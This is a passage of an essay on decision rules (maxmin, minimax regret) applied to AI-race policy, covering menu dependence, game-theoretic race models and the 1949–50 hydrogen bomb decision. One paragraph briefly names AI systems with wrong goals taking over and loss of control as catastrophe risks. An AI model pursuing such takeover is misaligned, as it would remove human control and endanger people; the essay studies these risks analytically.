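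Savage also saw that maxmin has a problem of its own. Adding a third option never changes how it ranks the other two, but it violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a state where two options do equally well (such as a catastrophe that is just as bad either way) should not affect the choice between them. Minimax regret satisfies that principle, but a third option can change its ranking of the other two. Savage argued that a rule that avoids both problems practically amounts to assigning probabilities to the states, and he later adopted that approach.

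*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* covers rules that score options by a continuous function of their regrets, with a larger regret never counting in an option's favor. It proves that if there are at least three options, and changing the payoffs of one never alters the ranking of two others, such a rule is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. The proof uses the fact that changing the third option can raise the regrets of the other two by equal amounts. If such shifts never alter the ranking, the ranking must depend on a weighted sum of regrets, and the weights behave as probabilities. No rule of this kind can therefore avoid menu dependence without in effect using probabilities.

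Later theorists asked which principles minimax regret does satisfy. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gave axioms for choices driven by anticipated regret, with minimax regret over a set of probability distributions as a special case. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several such systems into one framework. As Anderson and Zachary summarize it, Stoye keeps Chernoff's principle in two cases. Adding an option that isn't chosen can't change the decision if no option's outcome depends on the state, or if in every state some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

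*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares these axioms with those for the rival rules. One axiom, independence, requires that if one option is preferred to another, it is still preferred after both are mixed with the same third option. Expected utility satisfies independence for any menu. Maxmin with a set of probability distributions satisfies it only when the third option has a constant outcome. Minimax regret satisfies only a version of the axiom that refers to the menu.

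A person who follows minimax regret therefore has no single ranking of all possible options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) illustrates this with a player, Ida, who thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that her opponent will take a certain action. When Ida can choose from u, m, c and d, she is indifferent between u, m and c, but without u, she strictly prefers c to m. To describe her preferences, a theorist has to list what she would choose from each set of options.

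Maxmin and minimax regret are hard to tell apart when the available options stay the same. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz fix the set of actions and vary only which states the agent thinks possible. Either rule can then produce any pattern of choices that the other can, provided the analyst is free to pick the utilities. Someone who watched a government respond to new intelligence, without knowing its utilities, could therefore not tell which rule it followed.

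Stoye's main idea answers the objection by treating violations of Chernoff's principle as a sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the chooser can't reduce to a single set of odds. Suppose forecasters put the chance that the race is winnable between 30 and 60 percent, and the government minimizes the largest average regret over that range. If it can only settle or race, it races, because the largest average regret is 28 for racing and 36 for settling. Adding the safeguarded program raises these figures to 63 for racing and 56 for settling, so settling now ranks above racing, although the program ranks first at 48. If the forecasters narrow the range to between 40 and 60 percent, racing ranks above settling on both menus. With a single agreed probability, adding options could never reverse the order of the original two. Better forecasts, where anyone can get them, are therefore a direct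 remedy for menu dependence.

### Which additions matter, and who makes them

An added option changes the regrets of the others only if it sets a new best result in some state. Adding ten more versions of a national program, each a little worse than an existing option in every state, doesn't change how the existing options rank. Neither does adding a half-speed race worth 70 and 30, because racing is better in one state and settling is better in the other. On the original menu, the half-speed race would rank first, with a largest regret of 30, but the other two options would stay in the same order.

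In the decoy effect, a seller makes one product more attractive by placing an inferior version next to it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret can never show this effect, because a dominated decoy doesn't raise the best payoff in any state. The paper studies a mirror-image rule, which measures how far each option is above the worst one in each state and scores it by the smallest margin. Suppose settling yields 40 in both states, while racing yields 100 in one and 0 in the other. The two tie under this rule, but adding an option worth 0 in both states tips the choice to settling.

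Anderson and Zachary prove, however, that if an option y is strictly the best of the original options in some state k, then adding a single option with suitable payoffs will make y the minimax regret choice. The new option beats y in k by a gap larger than any regret y has in other states, and it falls short of the best payoff in every other state by more than that gap. The largest regret of y then equals the gap. The other original options have larger regrets in k, because they were already behind y there, and the new option has a larger regret in the other states. Therefore y has the smallest maximum regret.

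The theorem is sound, but the published proof uses a smaller gap that doesn't always work. Suppose y costs 8 in one state and 10 in the other, and its only competitor costs 9 and 0. The proof's formula gives a newcomer that costs 6 and 10, but the competitor still wins, with a largest regret of 3 against 10 for y. If the newcomer instead costs −3 and 12 (so that it earns money in the first state), y wins because its largest regret is 11, while the other two each have 12.

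If an option is best in some state, adding another option can make it win, but it need not be best in any. Settling won in the enlarged race table despite being best in neither state. Adding one option for every state can make any option win outright, unless another option is at least as good in every state, in which case the option is dominated and no addition can make it win outright. The added options put the new best result in each state the same large distance above the favored option's result. The favored option then has the same regret in every state, and each competitor has a larger regret in any state where it does worse than the favored option.

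Nobody drafting a real list of AI policies can invent payoffs at will. The theorem is a warning about influence, and the influence runs in a predictable direction. Officials who think the race unwinnable would rather settle than race, and in the first example they get their way by proposing something they like still better, the safeguarded program. Officials who think it winnable get their way in the second example by proposing attacks. Each group gains by putting an extreme version of its own view on the list, even if it knows the government will never adopt it. (Anderson and Zachary had a commercial version in mind, in which firms submit projects to a planner, and gaming of this sort is a live worry in British electricity planning.)

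Analysts seldom dispute estimates for options nobody intends to choose, but these estimates deserve as much scrutiny as those for the favorites because they can change the decision. Here, the government races if the safeguarded program is worth 55 in the unwinnable state and settles if the program is worth 65. The simplest check is to remove each losing option in turn and work out the choice again. If minimax regret favors racing only when attacking is an option, then a law or treaty that rules out attacks will also remove the regret argument for racing.

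Anderson and Zachary consider measuring regret from the median option in each state instead of the best. One extreme proposal has less effect on a median, and their theorem about added options no longer holds. But the median version makes the same two reversals as ordinary regret in the tables above. In the first, the largest shortfall from the median is 30 for settling and 20 for racing before the safeguarded program is added, and 0 for settling and 40 for racing afterward. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) tries to repair the regret rule by applying it repeatedly. The repeated rule satisfies eight desirable properties, which no common rule fully satisfies, but only in problems that meet certain extra conditions.

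### Can menu dependence be reasonable?

People's choices do depend on what other options are available, sometimes for good reasons. The economist Amartya Sen gave a well-known example in the 1990s. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance instead offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may prefer to go home. You would never take the cocaine, but you learn something about your host from the offer.

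A list of AI policies can be informative in the same way. If a defense ministry seriously proposes attacks on foreign laboratories, a minister might infer that the ministry has alarming intelligence about the rival, or that a settlement would soon break down. That is a good reason to revise the payoffs from settling and choose again, but it doesn't justify the reversals in the tables, where the payoffs from settling and racing stayed fixed. Sen's example defends people who learn something from the menu, and a maxmin chooser or an expected-utility maximizer can do that too.

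Manski's defense applies more directly. He lists Chernoff's objection among the arguments against minimax regret but favors the rule anyway, because it comes uniformly closest to the best possible choice. If the aim is to come close to the best, discovering a better possibility should matter. Before anyone thought of the safeguarded program, the government believed racing could leave it at most 40 worse off than the best it might have done. The true figure was 90, so on this view, adding the program to the options corrected a mistake.

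This defense works well when the facts settle which options are available, as in a medical trial with two treatments. It works less well for AI policy, where people disagree about which options are feasible. If no government could keep a safeguarded program slow for a decade while its rival sped ahead, the figure of 90 doesn't belong in the table and the government should go back to racing. Even when the options are agreed, the defense explains only why someone might care how far an outcome falls short of the best available one. Someone who only wants to know whether settling is better than racing can still object that the safeguarded program is irrelevant.

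Savage suggested a different reading, in which the states stand for people. A banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, but when it hears that goose is also available, it compromises on duck. This is reasonable if the members disagree and the committee wants to keep its unhappiest member as content as possible. A divided cabinet might work the same way. In the first race table, if the cabinet races, ministers who believe the race is unwinnable fall 40 short of what they consider the best option, and 90 short once the safeguarded program is available. Settling then leaves the two camps with complaints of 60 and 50. Menu dependence makes sense as a description of bargaining, but a cabinet that bargains this way rewards whichever camp asks for the most.

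Menus also change over time, which matters for a settlement that has to last. Suppose the government settles because the safeguarded program is available, and a year later the legislature cancels the program's funding. Under minimax regret, the government now prefers to race, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival or the technology. A rival that understood this would have reason to doubt the settlement from the start. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, examines how far choices can depend on the menu and still be consistent over time, and treats anticipated regret as a "minimal" case of such dependence.

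Minimax regret can lead to inconsistent choices even when the menu of options is fixed. Lim and Park study people who adopt a minimax regret plan before seeing data, and find many realistic settings in which they may reasonably want to abandon it afterward. For example, a drug regulator might publish an approval rule and then be reluctant to approve a drug that meets it. Their remedy requires the chooser to assign probabilities to the possible data, but not to the underlying states. A government that plans to settle now and reconsider when it knows more about its rival's progress could likewise be tempted to abandon its plan.

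### Trying the rules out

A rule with awkward axioms could still perform well. The random-cost test mentioned earlier had three options and two equally likely states, and the average cost was 0.3286 under minimax regret and 0.3429 under minimax cost. Picking the option with the lowest average cost across the two states, which is the best possible rule without knowing the state, gives exactly 0.325. Minimax regret therefore closes about four fifths of the gap between minimax cost and the best possible rule.

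However, the test favors minimax regret. The two states are equally likely by construction, and a third option only slightly disturbs the rule's match with even odds. A fairer test would make one state much more likely than the other without building that information into either rule. On the other hand, the test may also understate the advantage of regret, because the random costs include no state in which everything goes badly at once, which is where minimax cost tends to go wrong.

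Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020), in *The ecological rationality of decision criteria*, ran a larger contest modeled on natural selection. They generated symmetric two-player games with random payoffs and between 2 and 15 actions. For each game they drew a few random probability distributions over the opponent's actions and gave every player the same set. Expected-utility maximizers averaged the distributions and chose the action with the highest expected payoff. Maxmin players chose the action whose lowest expected payoff over the set was highest. Two other types minimized regret, one by averaging the regrets from each state and the other by comparing expected payoffs.

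These two kinds of regret can disagree. Suppose a bag holds ten marbles, of which seven are red, one is blue, and the other two could each be either color. A correct bet on red pays 1 and a correct bet on blue pays 3. Both bets have a maximum regret of 0.9 if regret is calculated for each possible draw and then averaged. If regret is instead the shortfall in expected payoff, red is the better bet because its maximum regret is 0.2, compared with 0.6 for blue.

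Each run covered 10,000 games. In one reported run, the average payoff against expected-utility maximizers was 32.29 for other expected-utility maximizers, 32.27 for players who averaged regrets, 32.15 for those who compared expected payoffs and 31.77 for maxmin players. Across the study, maxmin always seemed to be at a disadvantage, and expected utility generally did best. With payoffs up to 50, at least five actions and three or seven distributions, expected utility beat every other rule against every type of opponent in all ten runs, but it never did so with two actions.

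The differences are small, with less than 2 percent between the top and bottom results in that run. The contest also scores players by their average payoff over thousands of games, which is close to what an expected utility maximizer tries to maximize. No payoff is below zero, and no single game can eliminate a player. A state that loses a race for a decisive lead, or causes a catastrophe by racing, can't make up the loss over thousands of later games. Maxmin's poor record is therefore good evidence against using it for routine decisions, where losses average out, but much weaker evidence about a choice that a government makes once.

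## When the rival's choice depends on yours

Maxmin and minimax regret both assume that the choice can't affect the state of the world. That is reasonable for the weather, since rain falls whether or not the walker carries an umbrella. In a race for advanced AI, one of the biggest unknowns is what the rival will do, and the rival may decide after seeing what the government does.

The settlement in the earlier tables avoided this problem by guaranteeing the government a share in every state. Without an enforceable agreement, the government's only alternative to racing is to hold back without knowing whether its rival will do the same.

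### A rival that has already decided

Suppose first that the rival has already decided, and the government can't change its decision. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a table of this kind to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) Each side gets 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

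| Option | Rival restrains | Rival races | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so the government races under both rules. The rival reasons the same way, and each side ends up with 2 when each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither rule avoids this outcome, because choosing a dominant option never produces regret, and its worst outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative.

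Now suppose that restraint by both sides is worth 6, more than the 3 from winning a race. The other payoffs stay at 0 and 2. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side would choose restraint if it were sure the other would too.

| Option | Rival restrains | Rival races | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Race | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

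Under maxmin the government races, and under minimax regret it restrains. The two rules gave the opposite results when the government could settle for a guaranteed share, because settling meant it couldn't be left behind. A government that restrains can be left behind if its rival races, so restraint now has the worst outcome in the table. Minimax regret still favors restraint because racing against a rival willing to restrain has a regret of 3, while restraining against a rival that races has a regret of only 2.

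That result depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 4.5 instead of 6, the largest regret from racing would be 1.5, and the government would race under both rules even though both sides still liked mutual restraint best.

In a third kind of game, mutual racing is the worst outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive lead, but they leave this out of their tables. If we put −10 for mutual racing into the first table, both rules favor restraint. The worst outcome is then −10 for racing and 0 for restraint, and the largest regret is 10 for racing and 1 for restraint. If mutual racing is only slightly worse than being left behind, say −0.5, the government still restrains under maxmin but races under minimax regret. This is the same contrast as in the settlement tables, because restraint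 is again the safer option.

### The rival's policy as the state

If the rival observes the government's choice before acting, the rival's policy, rather than its action, can be treated as a fixed state. A policy is a plan for how to respond to whatever the government does, and the rival can have one before the government chooses. Three possible policies are to always race, to match the government, and to never race. The payoffs below are 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for restraining alone and 1 for mutual racing.

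| Option | Rival always races | Rival matches | Rival never races | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Race | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but racing no longer dominates, because against a rival that matches your choice, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 3. Minimax regret now favors restraint. Maxmin still favors racing, because the possible rivals include one that always races, and restraint yields 0 against it.

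Regret compares the government's payoff with the best it could have got by choosing differently, so it can change when the rival responds to the government's choice. If the rival's choice is fixed, a government that restrains alongside its rival gets 3 and has a regret of 1, because racing alone would have earned 4. But if the rival matches whatever the government does, racing would have led to a mutual race worth only 1. Restraint then has a regret of zero, and racing has a regret of 2.

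People who look back on a lost lead can easily make this error by imagining their own side moving faster while the rival does exactly what it did. The earlier race table's regret of 60 for settling may reflect the same error. That figure is correct only if "winnable" means that an all-out effort would have won even after the rival responded to it.

How dangerous a mutual race is can now change the choice, which it couldn't before. With the original payoff of 2 for mutual racing, the largest regret is 2 for restraint and 1 for racing, so minimax regret favors racing even when the states are the rival's policies. It favors restraint once mutual racing is worth less than 1.5. If we assign probabilities and mutual racing is worth 1, restraint has the higher expected utility once the chance that the rival will match exceeds one third.

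This result depends, though, on which of the rival's possible policies are included. A fourth policy is to race if the government holds back and give up if the government races. A rival that expects to lose an open contest might behave this way, and economists have built models of patent races in which laggards become discouraged. Against such a rival, restraint earns 0 and racing earns 4. Adding this column raises the largest regret of restraint from 1 to 4, and minimax regret favors racing again. Much of the disagreement about racing concerns whether it provokes rivals or discourages them.

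Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, found the same sensitivity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a player counts every conceivable policy of the rival as possible, minimizing regret means defecting (here, racing) in every round. Their proof relies on a rival that defects first and then cooperates for as long as the player defects, which they call extremely unreasonable. When they consider only rivals that match the player for some number of rounds and defect from then on, the player does best to cooperate for most of a long game. With the race payoffs above and ten rounds, a government that plans to match for nine rounds and race in the tenth has a largest regret of 2. One that races from the start has a largest regret of 18, because it may have given up many rounds of mutual restraint.

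Matching also takes time, because the rival must first notice that the government is racing. Suppose a matching rival begins with restraint, payoffs build up evenly over the period, and the rival needs a fraction d of the period to detect the race and respond. Racing then earns 4 for that fraction and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3d in all, so its regret against this rival is 2 − 3d. The largest regret for restraint is still 1. Minimax regret therefore favors restraint only if the rival responds within the first third of the period. If the response takes more than two thirds, racing dominates again. A race decided by a lead of a few months would give the rival even less time to respond.

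### Does racing make rivals race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if AGI is coming soon and could give its owner a decisive lead. They make their case by changing one payoff at a time.

The authors begin with the danger of a mutual race, listing five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong goals take over, someone misuses obedient systems, a frightened country starts a preventive war, many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse, or people gradually hand over power to AI. Making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the takeover risk. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time that a race doesn't allow. Racing also weakens technical safety work. A test that finds a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping, and if development runs twice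 as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. For these reasons, the authors lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1.

They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. An AI system that could dominate rivals far behind might not dominate those only slightly behind, and a large lead is hard to keep when foreign intelligence services can steal a finished model or sabotage a data center. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect what countries could gain by cooperating on safety.

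| What the table reflects | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Maxmin | Minimax regret, rival's action fixed | Minimax regret, rival's policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race | Race | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race | Restrain |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race | Restrain |
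| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race | Restrain | Restrain |

The last three columns apply the two rules to the paper's numbers, with always racing, matching and never racing as the rival's possible policies. If the rival's action is fixed, the danger of racing and the doubts about winning don't change the choice. According to the paper, racing stops being the dominant strategy once winning is worth 3, but it still weakly dominates restraint because it does equally well against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. Only the gains from cooperation change the choice, and only under minimax regret. When the state is the rival's policy instead, the added danger alone is enough to change the choice.

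The authors ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to identify the type of game, but minimax regret also depends on the sizes of the differences. If cooperation raised the payoff for mutual restraint only to 3.5, the order in the last row would be the same, but the government would race under minimax regret with the rival's action held fixed.

They give two reasons to think that rivals do respond. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only protection and that mutual restraint is hopeless. And a country that isn't racing can still influence a rival in other ways, through deterrence or cooperation. They also wrote in 2025 that no AGI race was under way. Governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers were moving between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were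 publishing many of their best models. Starting a race because one seemed inevitable could therefore have caused it. This evidence describes one moment, and it concerns how likely rivals were to race, which neither maxmin nor minimax regret takes into account.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the objection that some rivals will race whatever the government does. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and by racing the government would add only a little risk while reducing the chance that the rival gets a decisive lead. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, but reply that no real rival is certain to. Critics of a moratorium are less sure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to spend more than $53 billion on its way to superintelligence.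 But a company's investment plan doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States held back.

The reply that no rival is certain to race matters to someone who averages over possibilities. It has no effect under maxmin, because a stubborn racer only has to be possible. If that policy is removed from the list, the worst outcome is 3 for restraint and 1 for racing, so even a maxmin government restrains. Under minimax regret, the effect of a stubborn racer depends on how much worse being left behind is than a mutual race. In the policy table, being left behind is worth 0 and the difference is 1. Minimax regret would favor racing if being left behind were worth less than −1. At −3, for example, the difference would be 4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit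 risk of losing control of AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer an international agreement with verification and enforcement. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing, which makes a policy of matching possible. Enforcement, such as severe sanctions, lowers the payoff for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about a third approach, in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack the projects. It could buy time, but a mistaken belief about what is inside a data center might start a war.

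### Regret in games

Economists applied minimax regret to strategic situations well before anyone applied it to AI. Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Minimax-regret strategies for bargaining over several variables*, studied a buyer and a seller who submit sealed bids. Each chooses a bid that minimizes their largest possible regret, measured in profit. They can regret conceding more than they needed to or losing the deal by demanding too much.

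In *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, Renou and Schlag (2010) assume that each player believes the others will probably behave as predicted, but allows a small probability that they will do anything. If two firms sell identical goods under maxmin, each guards against a rival that charges no more than cost, so both charge cost and earn nothing. Under minimax regret, each firm also worries about charging too little if the rival's price turns out to be high. If production costs nothing and the probability of unpredictable behavior is 10 percent, the average price under this rule is about 26 percent of what a monopolist would charge. As in the assurance game, maxmin leads to all-out competition and minimax regret to some mutual restraint.

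Halpern and Pass treat the other player's possible actions as the states, remove every action that doesn't minimize the largest regret, and repeat with the actions that remain. Their main example is the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline damages two travelers' identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole-dollar amount from $2 to $100. If the claims match, the airline pays both owners that amount. If they differ, the owner who claimed less gets the lower amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower amount minus $2.

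Against someone who claims $100, it is better to claim $99. Against $99, it is better to claim $98, and so on down to $2. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone, is for both to claim $2. Maxmin also leads to a claim of $2, because any higher claim could earn nothing.

Minimax regret gives a very different answer. Any claim from 96 to 100 has a largest regret of 3. For example, someone who claims 97 against a claim of 50 gets 48, when a claim of 49 would have earned 51. Claims below 96 have a larger maximum regret. Someone who claims 95 against 100, for instance, gets 97 but could have had 101. The first round leaves only the claims from 96 to 100. If both players expect a claim in that range and choose from it themselves, 97 has a largest regret of 2 and each of the others still has 3, so the method predicts that both will claim $97.

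Halpern and Pass compare this with an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies. Of the 45 who named a single number, 33 chose 95 or more and only three chose 2. A claim of 97 performed best against all the entries, with an average payoff of $85.09, while a claim of 2 earned $3.92. The agreement is impressive for a rule that uses no probabilities, but the experiment describes what people do when the penalty is small and the stakes are trivial. It doesn't show that a government should follow the rule. A player who knew that the other would claim 97 would do better with 96.

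Minimizing regret doesn't always lead to cooperation either. Halpern and Pass prove that players who minimize regret always choose a dominant action if they have one, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a symmetric assurance game, they choose the action that does better against a rival who is equally likely to cooperate or not. In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation pays each player 10 and mutual caution pays each 1, but a player who cooperates alone gets −10. The largest possible regret is 11 for cooperating and 10 for caution, so both players choose caution and get 1 instead of 10.

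The paper also states that minimizing regret always leads to the peaceful action in the game of chicken, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome. This holds only if a player gains less by being aggressive against a peaceful player than by backing down against an aggressive one. In the race version above with −0.5 for mutual racing, those gains are 1 and 0.5, so the government minimizes regret by racing.

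### The race models of 2026

In several formal models from 2026, the rival makes its own choices. The players in the three models below maximize expected utility or expected discounted profit rather than following maxmin or minimax regret.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* models two states that each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, and a parameter for technological uncertainty controls how much. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so an advantage of 1 leaves the loser with nothing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the AI, in which case both states lose an amount C. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad.

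The paper gives formulas for the values of C at which a state would rather pause. The table below shows the resulting thresholds for two equally capable states. The minimax regret column uses the model's average payoffs for each pair of choices and assigns no probabilities to the rival's choice.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Minimax regret favors pausing | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
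|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.59 | C above 2.92 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.81 | C above 1.74 | C above 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.76 | C above 1.21 | C above 2.16 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.86 times as bad. Between those ratios, each state wants to do what the other does, which is the assurance game again. A state using maxmin pauses only above 8.86, because the worst case for pausing is that the rival races. A state using minimax regret pauses even when losing control is much less bad than that.

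A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive because there is less to lose by coming second. More uncertainty does too, because speeding up then does less to improve a state's odds of winning. The paper describes this parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. Including the possibility that neither does might strengthen the argument for a pause.

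The model also gives some support to the view that a rival may race regardless. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called "Subversion" in the paper. The leader has little reason to take the risk because it would probably win anyway, while the laggard's only real chance of winning is to race. A lead can therefore be a reason to pause, but the leader's pause doesn't always persuade the laggard to do the same.

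*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the level of risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is comparatively high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. This matching policy has some basis in what executives say. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused.

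If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes further than a firm would if it always expected its rival's technology to stay where it is. Such a firm makes the mistake described earlier of counting on gains that the rival's response would take away. But it too eventually finds that the risk outweighs the profit it expects. Real firms stop by that point because each knows that the other will see it stop and will stop too.

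The limit disappears if a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped. Both may then race forever, which makes the disaster certain. Firms may also race because they fear that a rival is what game theorists call a "crazy type", one that never stops. In one case, two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately, but they race until the disaster happens if each thinks the other is too likely to be crazy. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race forever, and at high levels, racing forever becomes very unlikely. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

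In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that keep in step with safety research, or "pace", give up some profit growth. If mutual racing raised each firm's profits by 10 percent a year and safety advanced at half the top speed, pacing would reduce that growth by 5 percentage points. Both firms would then be better off pacing if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5 percent a year.

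Restraint can be unstable even when it would leave both firms better off. In the simplest equilibria, where firms respond only to current capabilities and safety, low risk leads to racing and high risk to pacing, and either can persist over a range in between. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that stops pacing can hide new capabilities until it releases a product, which lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds.

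## The American decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In the winter of 1949–50, the United States had to decide whether to race for the hydrogen bomb without knowing whether the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. American atomic scientists had expected a gap of four or five years, but most officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. The news shocked them when President Harry Truman announced it on September 23.

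Some scientists and politicians wanted to reply with a crash program for a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to make hydrogen fuse, and would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Physicists had worked on the theory since 1942 without finding a practical design. In early October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort. The commission asked for the opinion of its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

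### The advisers' case for restraint

The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on October 30. Eight of its nine members opposed an all-out effort to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, and the ninth was abroad. The eight thought a concerted program had a better than even chance of success within five years, but they objected to the weapon itself. Its power had no upper limit, because adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, would always make a bigger explosion, and its main use would be to kill people across hundreds of square miles.

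The eight disagreed about how to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex stating that nobody should ever build one and that America could limit war by its example. In a minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed that Truman invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. Such a pledge might hold even without inspectors, because no country could be sure its design worked without a test, and other countries could probably detect a test from far away.

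In both annexes, committee members argued that even if the Soviet Union built the Super, America already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. The committee also recommended producing more atomic bombs, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. America would therefore have kept advancing its other nuclear weapons without developing the Super.

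One member, Lee DuBridge, later quantified the military argument (Galison and Bernstein 1989). He reasoned that the area a bomb destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys 100 times the area. He thought that about thirty atomic bombs would be as effective as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would take material and reactor time that could have made eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super was only two or three times as cheap per square mile destroyed.

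The commissioners split three to two against the Super. Their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman a memorandum in which all five accepted that a Super program might not greatly increase America's power to retaliate by 1956, and that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as fast as America.

The advisers did not fully explain their position. Galison and Bernstein point out that the majority thought unconditional renunciation was safe, while the minority's condition implied that America would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one. Neither group gave reasons for its view. They also did not explain why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and turned against it only when others wanted to speed it up. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon.

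### The fear of a Soviet monopoly

Advocates of the Super focused on what would happen if the Soviet Union built it and America didn't. The physicist Edward Teller, its most persistent champion, wrote in October that if the Russians demonstrated one first, "our situation will be hopeless." The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the country's senior military officers, called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and added that American restraint would not stop others from developing the bomb. Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, warned that renouncing the bomb could easily lead to "unilateral possession" by the Soviet government. He thought a Soviet program might already be well along, since the work could take as little as two years.

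Each of them compared having the Super with not having it if the Soviet Union succeeded in building one. The difference between those outcomes is a regret in Savage's sense, though none of them could have been following his rule, which he did not publish until 1951.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, rejected the claim that the existing arsenal was enough. In a letter to Truman, McMahon (1949) accused the Super's opponents of inconsistency for treating it as a new order of destruction while claiming that existing bombs could match it. He calculated that it would take 143 atomic bombs to equal one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He argued that an attacker who used half a dozen Supers on the largest industrial areas could also use hundreds of atomic bombs on air and sea bases, destroying much of the victim's ability to strike back.

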